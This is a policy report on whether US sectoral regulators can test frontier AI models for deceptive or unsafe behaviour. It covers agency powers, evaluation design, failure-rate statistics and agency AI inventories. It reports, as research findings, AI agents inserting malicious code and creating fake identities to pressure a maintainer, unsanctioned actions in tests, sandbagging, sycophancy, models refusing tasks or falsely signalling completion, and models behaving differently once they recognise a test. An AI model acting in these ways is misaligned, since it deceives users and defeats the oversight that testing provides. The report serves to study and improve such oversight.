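# Can sectoral regulators test frontier AI models for deceptive or unsafe behaviour?

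## Which agencies regulate AI in use, and what technical capacity means

A sectoral regulator is a government agency that oversees one industry or one kind of conduct, such as medicines, banking or consumer protection. In the United States, the main ones that deal with artificial intelligence (AI) are the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the agencies that supervise banks. Congress created them for other purposes, and they encounter AI only when it appears in their own field, such as in a diagnostic device or a brokerage app. Some of these products now run on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. These models can give advice on almost any subject, but they can also mislead people or act unsafely. A sectoral regulator's ability to detect such behaviour without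 relying on the developer's account depends partly on its legal powers and partly on whether it has the people and equipment to run a test.

These older agencies apply most of the AI law that binds companies today because Congress has not given the job to anyone else. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that fewer than 30 of the hundreds of recent bills mentioning AI had become law by May 2025. None of those laws gave an agency broad authority over how companies develop or use AI. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI and to work through existing regulators and industry-led standards instead. By September 2026, lawmakers were under pressure to do more after a series of warnings from industry leaders, but they could not agree on whether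 regulation was Congress's job, according to NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026).

There is a reasonable case for leaving AI regulation to existing agencies. One version, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, is that AI systems are tools, most of the places where people might use them already have a regulator, and so agencies may often need no new legal powers. This argument works better for uses of AI than for the models themselves. The federal government briefly regulated models. A 2023 executive order required developers to report on the training and testing of any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected that such a threshold ignores the setting in which people use a model, which creates much of the risk. Some states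 have since moved to regulate developers directly. New York's RAISE Act created an office to oversee large developers of frontier models, and the state put that office inside its Department of Financial Services (PJ Media, 2026).

### What each agency may do

The FDA has the strongest position, because it can act before a product goes on sale. Its authority covers medical devices, including software intended by its maker for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that Congress has excluded several kinds of software, including programs that encourage a healthy lifestyle without reference to disease, and some that advise clinicians who can check the basis of the advice themselves. For software that still counts as a device, the route to market depends on risk. Most AI devices so far count as moderate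 risk, and their makers usually seek clearance by showing that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. A new kind of device of low or moderate risk can instead go through de novo classification. High-risk devices need full approval, which requires clinical evidence. The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices through these routes.

The FTC mostly acts once a product is already in use. It enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Under the definitions in its overview of its powers (FTC, 2025), a practice is deceptive if it involves a material statement, omission or act that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. To investigate, the agency can issue a civil investigative demand, which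 compels a company to hand over documents and physical items, give testimony and answer written questions. It can also order companies to file special reports for a general study, even when it suspects no violation. If it finds a violation, it can order the company to stop or ask a court for an injunction. Fines generally apply when a company breaks the FTC's order or a specific FTC rule.

The FTC uses "deceptive" to describe a company's conduct towards consumers. Model deception means that a model produces false or misleading output in a way that serves a goal, rather than by mistake. Either can occur without the other. A chatbot that gets a drug dose wrong by mistake could make its maker's advertising deceptive in the FTC's sense, and a model that deceives its testers might never mislead a consumer.

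The SEC oversees AI through two sets of rules. Public companies must tell investors the truth about their business, including their AI products. Investment advisers and brokers must register, follow conduct rules and submit to examinations. The law firm KJK (2026) points to the Marketing Rule, which bars advisers from making untrue or unsubstantiated promotional claims. According to Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), the SEC and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, have both stated that a registered firm's obligations stay the same when it uses generative AI to advise retail investors.

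Banks answer to supervisors who inspect their internal operations, chiefly the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The Center for American Progress lists nine federal bodies involved in financial regulation, plus FINRA. Bank supervisors have long expected banks to practise model risk management, which means validating and monitoring the models they rely on, including those from outside vendors. The three agencies rewrote their guidance in April 2026, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative AI on the grounds that it is "novel and rapidly evolving".

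### One chatbot and four regulators

Suppose a developer offers a general chatbot to the public. A user asks it about a lump on her neck and then asks where to put her savings. A medical software company, a brokerage and a bank have each licensed the same model for their own products.

The FDA's authority over a health chatbot depends on what the developer intends it for. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 with a notice that it "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Quincy Martin and Alex Peile, in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), argue that the notice is not decisive, because the FDA may infer intent from other evidence, including a product's design and what the company knows about how customers use it. On their reading, diagnosis is one of the intended uses of a health chatbot without guardrails against self-diagnosis,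 and the FDA can regulate the developer directly.

The argument is weakest where it infers intent from missing guardrails. Makers of many products can foresee uses they do not intend, and Law360 reports that courts have not yet worked out when a chatbot is a medical device and when it is a "wellness" product, which state law on the practice of medicine may govern. The FDA could not settle the question by announcing its own view, because courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute after the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision. A writer in Reason (2025) argued that the FDA should stay out because treating mental health chatbots as devices would add costs to simple tools that help people. This is an objection to using the power and leaves open whether the FDA has it.

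The medical software company is an easier case, because the FDA regulates it as a device manufacturer if it sells a diagnostic product. But the FDA then deals with that company, which may know little about the model underneath its product. The FDA has acknowledged that such products can rely on foundation models (general-purpose models on which others build) that "may not themselves be medical devices". Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported that developers of these models vary in how much they disclose about training data and testing. Under one approach in the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA would evaluate the final product that patients or clinicians use, not the foundation model alone, according to the professional society RAPS. The FDA said that the paper changes no policy, and it left open whether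 the ideas would need new legal powers.

The SEC faces a similar uncertainty over the savings question. Someone whose business is advising others about securities usually has to register as an investment adviser, but the law exempts genuine publishers. A federal court applied that exemption to the financial website Seeking Alpha in 2024. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, notes in its summary of the ruling that exempt publications should not be personal communications. A chatbot's answer to one user about her own savings looks personal, so the exemption may not apply. Even then, the developer is not necessarily an adviser. Mondaq reported that Daly, an SEC division director, listed among the unsettled questions whether a model would need to register as an adviser and, if so, "How would we supervise it?" The brokerage, by contrast, is already registered and answers for the advice it gives through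 the model.

The supervisors' guidance expects a bank to validate a vendor's model, so they direct their questions to the bank. The FTC has no legal authority over banks, but it can pursue the developer. It has the clearest route to the developer of all four regulators, because it does not need to show that the chatbot is a device or that the developer is an adviser. It does need to show that a practice misleads or injures consumers. *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told lawmakers in April 2026 that the agency should not become an overarching regulator of the technology.

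Oversight by these agencies leaves large gaps. A developer might disclaim medical and financial uses, advertise modestly, and still release a chatbot that gives slightly bad advice to millions of people. None of the four agencies would have had to examine the model before release. The gap is wider for faults that aren't specific to one sector. If a model tends to mislead users about what it has done, it can do so in the medical product, the brokerage app and the bank, and each regulator would see only the cases in its own field.

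### The five parts of technical capacity

In its March 2026 framework, the White House asked Congress to ensure that national security agencies have "sufficient technical capacity to understand frontier AI model capabilities". It made no such request for the sectoral regulators, to whom the same document leaves AI in medicine, finance and commerce. In this report, technical capacity means having all five of the following: legal power to require tests or results, access to the model, skilled staff, tools and computing power, and the means to act on a result.

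An agency that has four of the five may be no better off than one with none. For example, it may have the legal power to demand documents but lack the access it needs to test a model. According to an article in Lawfare, companies treat their algorithms and data as trade secrets, so a government without investigatory powers sees little of them. But the FTC's summary of its investigative demands mentions only records, testimony, written answers and physical items, not running experiments on a company's systems. Agency staff could open an account and question the public chatbot, but they would be testing the finished product, filters included, in whatever version the developer was serving that day. Seeing the model without its filters, or an earlier version that harmed someone, requires the developer's cooperation or a legal order.

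Access to a model is of little use to an agency without staff who know how to test it. John Nay and Troy Paredes, a former SEC commissioner, argue this in *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI's Frontier*, published in The Regulatory Review. They imagine an agency's lawyers prompting language models to see how the models interpret legal obligations, and add that doing so systematically, on a large enough sample, takes engineers who can automate the work. Both men work at the AI company Norm Ai and favour lighter rules for AI, but a simple calculation supports their point about engineers. If a chatbot gives dangerously misleading advice in one conversation out of a thousand, a lawyer who tries ten conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing such advice. To have a 95% chance, the agency needs about 3,000 conversations and a reliable way to grade them, which requires tools and computing power.

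The power to act matters just as much. The FDA can keep a device off the market, and the AI Now Institute attributes much of the agency's strength to this kind of power. Fines are weaker because, as the institute observes, they can amount to "little more than a budget line" for the largest technology firms. Bank supervisors have for now given up some of their leverage in this area, because the April 2026 guidance is not enforceable and the agencies state that banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it. An examiner who found a badly validated model would need some other legal ground to make the bank fix it.

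### Five activities that go by the name of evaluation

Agencies, companies and legislators use "evaluation" for several different activities, which makes it easy to overestimate how much testing goes on. An agency can do work that counts as evaluation under some of these uses every day without ever prompting a model. Many of the AI bills in recent Congresses emphasised reports on evaluations that companies run on themselves.

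One activity is reviewing evidence that a company submits. If a company applied to sell the chatbot as a diagnostic aid, it would test the chatbot and send the results to the FDA, whose reviewers would judge whether the results supported the application. The reviewers can ask for more, but they work from the company's tests.

Investigation after harm starts from a complaint or an injury and works backwards through records. Its advantage is that it examines what the model did to real users, which no test reproduces exactly. The AI Now Institute criticises this approach as ad hoc, often too late to repair the damage, and reliant on bodies with few resources to do the hardest work.

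Checking a company's claims about its AI is narrower than testing how the AI behaves. In 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, a public company that had overstated how advanced its AI product was. In such a case, the agency examines whether the company's statement was true. If a developer makes few claims about its model, the agency has little to check, however the model behaves.

Bank examiners spend much of their time reviewing a bank's controls, such as whether it validated the model, who approved it, and what staff do when it fails. Good controls make bad outcomes less likely, but they are evidence about the bank, and a bank with excellent procedures can still be wrong about how its chatbot behaves.

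The last of the five activities is behavioural evaluation, which tests the model directly. The agency, or someone working for it, puts the model into set situations and records what it does. This is the only activity in which the regulator chooses the situations the model faces, and it needs the most access, staff and tools.

Some governments test advanced AI models through an AI safety institute, a government body that usually has no power to regulate them. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in 2026) in the Commerce Department, and the British one is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). If an institute finds that a model deceives people, it generally has to persuade the developer to fix the model or pass the finding to an agency that can require a fix.

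## What testing a model for deceptive or unsafe behaviour requires

Language models usually answer the same question a little differently each time, so one good answer is weak evidence that later answers will also be good. In a behavioural evaluation, testers therefore run many trials and count the failures. They then use the count to estimate how often the model would misbehave in real use, which accounts for most of the difficulty.

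*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how UK AISI tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants inside an AI company. The models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Stronger models are now available, but a regulator testing a brokerage's chatbot would go through much the same steps.

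### Stating the behaviour of concern

Testers need a description of the behaviour precise enough that two people reading the same transcript would usually agree on whether it occurred. Souly and colleagues started from the specific fear that a model might quietly do safety work badly and so make later models more dangerous. For the brokerage, the description might be that the chatbot tells a customer something false or misleading about a product's cost or risk, in a way that makes a sale more likely.

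The description also has to specify whether testers are measuring what the model can do (its capabilities) or what it tends to do (its propensities). To measure a capability, testers try as hard as they can to elicit the behaviour, and a single success may be enough. They have to avoid eliciting it when measuring a propensity, because they want to know how often it appears by itself. Suppose a brokerage has instructed its chatbot to "focus on the benefits" of in-house funds, and the chatbot leaves out a fee. The chatbot can clearly mislead by omission, but it may have been following the instruction. Testers could run the same conversations without that instruction. If the chatbot then mentions the fee, the brokerage's instructions are at least as much to blame as the model.

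UK AISI encountered a fairly clear case of model deception in the summer of 2026, but most cases that a sectoral regulator would meet are less clear. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that AI agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it.

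Testers need to distinguish deception from error. For example, a medical product might tell a doctor that it has checked a drug database for interactions when the lookup failed. The model may just have produced the sentence that normally appears at that point in such reports. Testers can run the case in two versions, one where admitting the failure leads to a low score and another where it carries no penalty. If the false statement appears about equally often in both, error is the better explanation. If it appears mainly when admitting the failure is penalised, it serves a goal and so counts as deception.

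Sycophancy, telling users what they seem to want to hear, is harder to separate from deception. Suppose a user writes that she is sure the lump on her neck is nothing, and the chatbot agrees, although it tells another user who describes the same lump neutrally to see a doctor. The chatbot could evidently have given the first user the better answer, and the worse one pleased her, so one could call this deception to win approval. Developers tend to count sycophancy separately. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, for example, lists it and hallucination as different measures. Testers can reasonably count it either way if they decide before they see the results. They should also vary the wording of the questions, since UK AISI found in April 2026 that the phrasing of a user's message affects how sycophantic a model is.

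Researchers call deliberate underperformance on tests sandbagging. Souly and colleagues had models work alone on a task and signal when it was complete. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often sent the signal without attempting the task. The researchers treated this as a form of refusal, which seems right, because the models used the signal to avoid an exercise they objected to. A model that signalled completion but submitted plausible, deliberately poor work would be sandbagging, and would also be deceiving anyone who relied on the work.

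These comparisons show how a model's behaviour changes when one feature of the situation changes. That is probably enough for a regulator, even though none of them shows what the model "really" intends.

### Building realistic scenarios

Souly and colleagues built their scenarios on Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model plays the user and simulates the results of any software tools the target model calls. They found that the standard version often produced unrealistic situations, with suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results. To fix this, they intercepted the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, sends to the company's servers, and used them to recreate its tools and instructions. When Sonnet 4.5 compared transcripts from the two set-ups, it judged the new one less like a test 74% of the time.

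The team then varied four features of each scenario: the purpose of the research, the activity involved, whether the research would change the target model, and whether a user was present. The two newest Claude models often refused to help, and these variations showed that the purpose of the research explained far more of the refusals than any threat to the model did. A financial regulator might similarly vary the product, the customer's knowledge and the size of the commission.

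Building such scenarios takes software engineers and people who know the field. Regulators may have an advantage in field knowledge, because complaints and examination files contain real conversations that went wrong. Time is a bigger constraint. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European Union's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but that outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week or less. It adds that testers with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods or rerun tests that failed. An agency that waited until it had access to start writing scenarios would probably run out of time.

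Tests of agents, which can act as well as talk, also need containment. According to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026), the models in UK AISI's summer tests took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, and the institute changed its protocols afterwards. A regulator that gave an agent live internet access could cause the kind of harm it was trying to prevent.

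### Choosing the level of access

The simplest way to test a model is through its public interface, which is enough to check whether a finished product misleads people. But usage limits may prevent testers from running enough trials.

Testing a version without safeguards separates the model's own behaviour from the effect of its filters. Developers already keep such versions, or something close to them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the two are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos only to vetted users. Mythos still has some safety training, so testers who want to know the worst a model can do may need a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests.

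Reasoning traces, the text that many models produce while working towards an answer, can reveal that a model reached the right answer but gave a different one. Souly and colleagues had full traces for the Anthropic models but not for GPT-5, so they could say much less about GPT-5. They saw no mention from GPT-5 of being in a test, but they could not see most of the text where it might have mentioned this.

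The deepest access is to a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers can search this activity for patterns linked to lying or to recognising a test, and can suppress a pattern to see whether the model's behaviour changes. Charnock and colleagues call this access white-box when it is complete and grey-box when it is partial. With black-box access, researchers can only send inputs and read outputs, though this can include reading reasoning traces and testing versions without safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of current outside evaluations.

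Developers have reasons to resist giving testers deeper access, since it makes a model easier to copy and its defences easier to get around, and supervising outside testers takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think technical controls can deal with much of this, for example by letting testers work through an interface while the model stays on the developer's servers. They suggest basic access for a minor update and deeper access for a model much more capable than its predecessors. That seems a sensible rule for safety institutes. For a regulator concerned with one product, I would put more weight on a guarantee that the version tested is the version on sale than on depth of access, although the literature on outside testing concentrates on depth.

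### Running and grading the trials

Running a model many times is fairly cheap. *Risky-Bench* (2026), a safety test for agents that help with everyday tasks, used about 1,000 trials per model, averaging 20 turns each. The paper estimates that this took 100 million input tokens and 50 million output tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, the same trials would cost about $2,800, and a single question and answer of 1,000 tokens each would cost about 5 cents.

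Development often costs more than the final run. The main experiments in *MAS-Guard* (2026), a study of safety filters for AI agents, cost about $14,000, but earlier development and side experiments brought the total to roughly $80,000. Testers who host a model themselves also need hardware. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a study of how agents recover from mistakes, ran each local model on eight graphics processors, one trial at a time. Running 32 trials in parallel could occupy 256 processors.

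Testers then have to decide which trials were failures. They usually give this job to another language model, with written instructions, because people cannot read tens of thousands of transcripts. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, 184 agent trials cost about $260 to run and $120 to grade this way.

Model graders raise false alarms and miss real failures. Souly and colleagues' grader flagged a small share of transcripts as sabotage, and every flagged transcript that they reviewed by hand was a false alarm. In most cases, the model had given reasonable grounds for a choice that was not the best one. Missed failures are harder to find. The researchers note that the grader was difficult to tune because they had no confirmed cases of sabotage. One remedy is to plant examples written for the purpose among the transcripts and see how many the grader catches.

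Grading also needs people who know the subject. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known test of expert knowledge, and found that 16 of the official answers were wrong or physically impossible. An engineer without medical training might not notice a similar mistake in an answer key on drug doses.

Tests that use human participants take much longer. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results from a biological-risk exercise in which 32 participants each had up to 16 hours. If everyone used the full time, the exercise took 512 hours of participants' time, or about three months of one person's work, not counting grading.

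### From clean trials to a failure rate

If a model's true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. When testers see no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%. For small p this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 trials without a failure rule out a failure rate above about 1% with 95% confidence, and ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such trials.

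Even that standard permits 100 failures a day from a chatbot that holds a million conversations daily and fails in 1 of every 10,000.

A good model can also easily fail this standard. A model that fails once in 30,000 trials on average has a third of the maximum allowed failure rate, but only a 37% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a failure. If testers allow one failure, they need about 47,000 trials to support the same claim. If the grader catches only 80% of failures, testers need 37,500 clean trials instead of 30,000.

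Running 30,000 agent trials would cost about $84,000 at current prices and the token counts in *Risky-Bench*. Grading them at the rate in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* would add about $20,000. A large agency could afford this, and tests using short chatbot conversations would cost far less.

Published safety tests are often much smaller. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes UK AISI's review of 122 runs by seven models. The models took 19 actions outside their assigned scope, in 10 of the runs. That is about 8% of runs, with a plausible range of roughly 4% to 15% if the runs are independent. The sample was large enough to show that the problem exists, but the institute had switched off filters against cyber misuse and allowed internet access, so the rate can't be applied to ordinary use. Even if all 122 runs had been clean, a failure rate of up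 to about 2.5% would have been possible.

Testers can sometimes run fewer trials by concentrating on the risky situation. Suppose customers ask about a particular high-fee product in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, and the chatbot would mislead people only in those conversations. Its overall rate of misleading people would then exceed 1 in 10,000 only if it misled people in more than 10% of the conversations about that product. About 30 trials of such conversations with no misleading answers are enough to rule this out. But testers must know how often the situation arises, which usually means getting usage data from the company, and must be right that the behaviour does not occur elsewhere.

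The calculation also assumes independent trials, but failures tend to cluster. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much repetition and small changes matter. The Google researchers wrote 544 questions that people find easy, in groups of four closely related questions, and tested 18 models on them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged about 86% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and related questions. They reached 100% when one success in four was enough, so they could answer the questions but did not do so reliably.

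These were mistakes, not deception, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. The researchers built the families from questions that at least one model in a trial panel had got wrong, so the failure rates are probably higher than in everyday use. Still, a regulator that asked each question once would have seen nearly perfect performance.

Correlation between results from the same scenario can greatly reduce how much information a large test provides. A common correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of trials per scenario and r is the correlation between results within a scenario. With 1,000 trials in each of 30 scenarios and a correlation of only 0.01, the 30,000 trials provide about as much information as 2,700 independent ones. If none of them shows the behaviour, the test rules out only rates above about 1 in 900. Writing more scenarios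 would help more than rerunning the same ones, but it takes more expert time.

### When the model recognises the test

All of these calculations are valid only if the model behaves in the test as it would in use. A model that recognises it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, may behave differently, and running more trials would not correct for this.

One way to measure whether a model can distinguish tests from real use is to show it transcripts and ask which come from tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts. Each model's score is how often it would rank a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three closed-source families. This shows that models can tell the difference when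 asked, but not how often they consider the question unprompted.

Another way to tell whether a model recognises a test is to read what it writes. Souly and colleagues found that the pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. These rates are lower bounds, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) makes this point about its own very low rates, and Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5's evaluation awareness was "significant, and not always verbalized".

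Examining a model's internal activity can, at least partly, reveal test recognition that the model doesn't state. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites internal signs of test recognition on about 26% of problems in a standard coding test and 16% in a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports higher figures from Anthropic's latest automated audits. Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let that shape a substantive choice, in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures are also estimates, because they depend on another model's judgement of the internal evidence.

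If a model recognises 43% of tests and always behaves well in those, only about 17,100 of 30,000 clean trials carry information about its behaviour in use, and the upper bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 5,700. That increase would be tolerable if recognition were spread evenly across scenarios, but it is unlikely to be. If the model recognises every scenario in which deception would help it, the test provides no evidence about the behaviour it was designed to detect.

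Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, because, as Li and colleagues point out, it may have worked out that actions in a simulation have no consequences. So testers can't simply add a safety margin. They need to know how recognition changes behaviour, and cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives almost no estimate of this. *The Evaluation Differential* describes a related worry about work by OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, in which training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but also made models more aware of their situation. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models noticing the test.

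Developers sometimes set aside results when a model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic did not publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 from a set of extreme scenarios, including blackmail, because the model had shown many clear signs of recognising the tests. Anthropic did not trust its behaviour there to represent what it would do in a real emergency (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Some methods partly address the problem of models recognising tests. Researchers with white-box access can suppress the internal patterns linked to test recognition and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which it did. Another method takes a real conversation, removes the last reply and has the new model write a replacement. These tests are realistic, but they need real conversations, which companies hold and users may not want a government agency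 to read.

Sectoral regulators may find it easier than safety institutes do to test a model without making it suspicious. Souly and colleagues distinguish between suspicion caused by fake-looking surroundings and suspicion caused by an unusual task. On ordinary coding tasks, their improved set-up was realistic enough that the models could barely tell it from real use. The models still recognised the sabotage scenarios as tests because the stakes were so high. Questions about savings or a sore throat are not unusual, and if one makes a model suspicious in a test, it should do so in real use too. However, the evidence comes from coding and from older models, and newer ones may notice subtler clues.

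### The minimum for running a test, and for judging one

To test one product credibly, an agency would need a fixed version of the model that matches the one on sale, enough usage for tens of thousands of trials, and preferably reasoning traces and the ability to turn filters off. The UK AISI study had five authors, so five is a reasonable guide to team size. The brokerage test might need two engineers, a statistician, a specialist in model behaviour and a securities examiner. Over the 20 business days in the European code, they would work a combined 100 days, not counting time spent preparing scenarios in advance. Computing might cost a few thousand dollars for a short-conversation chatbot and $100,000 or more for an agent, and development would cost extra. An agent test would also need an isolated environment and someone responsible for monitoring it.

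Such tests would support a claim about how often a product misbehaves in the situations the agency thought to include. To claim that the underlying model has no hidden behaviours, the agency would need white-box access and skills that are much scarcer.

Judging someone else's test takes far less than running one. An expert in the field and a statistician with some knowledge of language models could do it in days, without special computing. They would need the definition of a failure, the scenarios, the exact model version and safeguards tested, the number of trials per scenario, the grader's instructions and error rates, and whatever the company measured about evaluation awareness. They would also need the transcripts and the right to choose which ones to read. Companies worried about secrecy could provide all this in what *Frontier AI Auditing* calls a clean room, an isolated setting for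 examining sensitive material.

Reviewers could also rerun a few hundred trials through an ordinary account. This would catch a company that had badly misreported its results or tested a different model. It could not confirm a very low failure rate, because 300 clean reruns would still be consistent with a rate of 1%, which is 100 times the 1 in 10,000 a company might claim.

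## What staffing data and AI inventories reveal about agencies' skills

Outsiders judging whether a federal agency has the staff to run a behavioural evaluation can look mainly to federal staffing data and the agency's AI inventory, the public list it must compile of its own AI uses. Neither was designed to show whether an agency can test a company's model, and it is easy to mistake a long inventory for expertise.

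### What an inventory counts

President Trump created the inventory requirement by executive order in December 2020, and Congress later wrote it into law. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the details. Its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a use case as a specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI to advance its mission, improve its decisions or benefit the public. Agencies list uses at every stage, from those in development to those recently retired. They can report 20 routine uses together, such as drafting documents or transcribing meetings, and can leave out most basic and applied research.

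The form has fields for the problem an AI system is meant to solve, its outputs, its vendor and the data used to train or evaluate it, but not for the number of people who work on the system, their training or their computing budget. Agencies answer questions about testing only for deployed uses that they classify as "high-impact". Those questions are about the agency's own system, such as whether anyone tested it before deployment.

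The totals are a rough guide even to adoption. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies in 2025, 69% more than the year before. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counted 3,611 uses at 56 agencies. It put the growth at 105% because it started from a lower figure for 2024. Some of the growth came from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, which a spokeswoman attributed to fuller reporting, including research projects that NASA had previously left out, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. That jump doesn't show a similar rise in the skills of NASA's engineers. Brookings also found that some agencies listed statistical programming languages such as R as AI uses, while others did not.

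Still, if an agency tested companies' models, its inventory might well list that testing. A securities regulator that used language models to question a brokerage's chatbot and grade its answers would be using AI to advance its mission, and OMB tells agencies to include a use when they are unsure. The absence of such an entry is therefore some evidence, though far from conclusive, that the agency does no such testing. An agency might not count an examiner typing questions into a chatbot by hand, or might treat early work as research. It can also withhold entries that disclosure law protects, which could cover a live investigation.

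### The health department and the FDA

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the FDA, reported 447 uses of AI in 2025, up from 271 in 2024 and the most of any agency. Fierce Biotech's *AI use is surging across HHS* puts the FDA's growth at 148%, based on an analysis by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank. It also gives figures, which it calls percentages, for the FDA's uses at each stage: 13 in pre-deployment, 12 in pilots, 42 deployed and none retired.

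Those numbers add up to 67, so they can't be percentages of the whole. They are almost certainly counts, because the equivalent figures for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), another part of HHS, add up to 124, the number of AI uses that Federal News Network's *NIH expands AI pilots amid staffing reductions* (2026) reported for NIH. If so, the FDA had 67 uses in 2025, compared with about 27 the year before.

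The FDA's entries in HHS's 2024 inventory include automation tools for bioequivalence assessments, which check that a generic drug acts in the body as the original does. FDA staff also have an internal AI tool called Elsa. Reviewers who use Elsa every day probably learn something about the mistakes language models make, which would help them question a manufacturer's evidence, but using a chatbot does not teach people how to design a test with a known error rate.

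The closest thing to a model evaluation in the press coverage of HHS's list is a pilot at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). FedScoop's *HHS's reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff 'shortage'* describes the pilot, which used Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches for information and writes reports. The inventory entry cites an internal study in which 94% of prompts led to "successful, high-quality reports". The agency measured the performance of a frontier developer's product, and somebody had to choose the prompts and decide what counted as success. But the CDC was a customer checking whether the tool was useful. A report with a well-hidden falsehood might have counted as a success, depending on how closely the graders checked it.

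HHS's inventory contains little about how the department tests even its own systems. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* reports that HHS classed only two entries as high-impact, neither of them from the FDA. Both were still in pre-deployment, so OMB's questions about testing applied to none of the entries in the inventory. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, questioned whether HHS was interpreting "high-impact" opportunistically to avoid safeguards.

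Other agencies classed many more uses as high-impact, but often left their inventory entries incomplete. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses across government lacked some of the required information about risk controls. An agency can test carefully and still fill in its forms badly, so the gaps are weak evidence about skill, but they often prevent outsiders from checking it.

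### Financial and consumer regulators

Independent regulators have to compile inventories too. OMB's guidance exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, but none of the regulators discussed here. FINRA falls outside the requirement because it is a private body. The Federal Reserve, the SEC and the FTC each publish an inventory on their websites.

The 2025 lists appear to be the latest, and the SEC's page still offered its 2025 inventory in October 2026. The SEC and the FTC now call these lists "super intelligence" inventories, after President Trump changed the government's term for AI. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) reported in *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* that the State Department had extended the change to emails, speeches and job titles.

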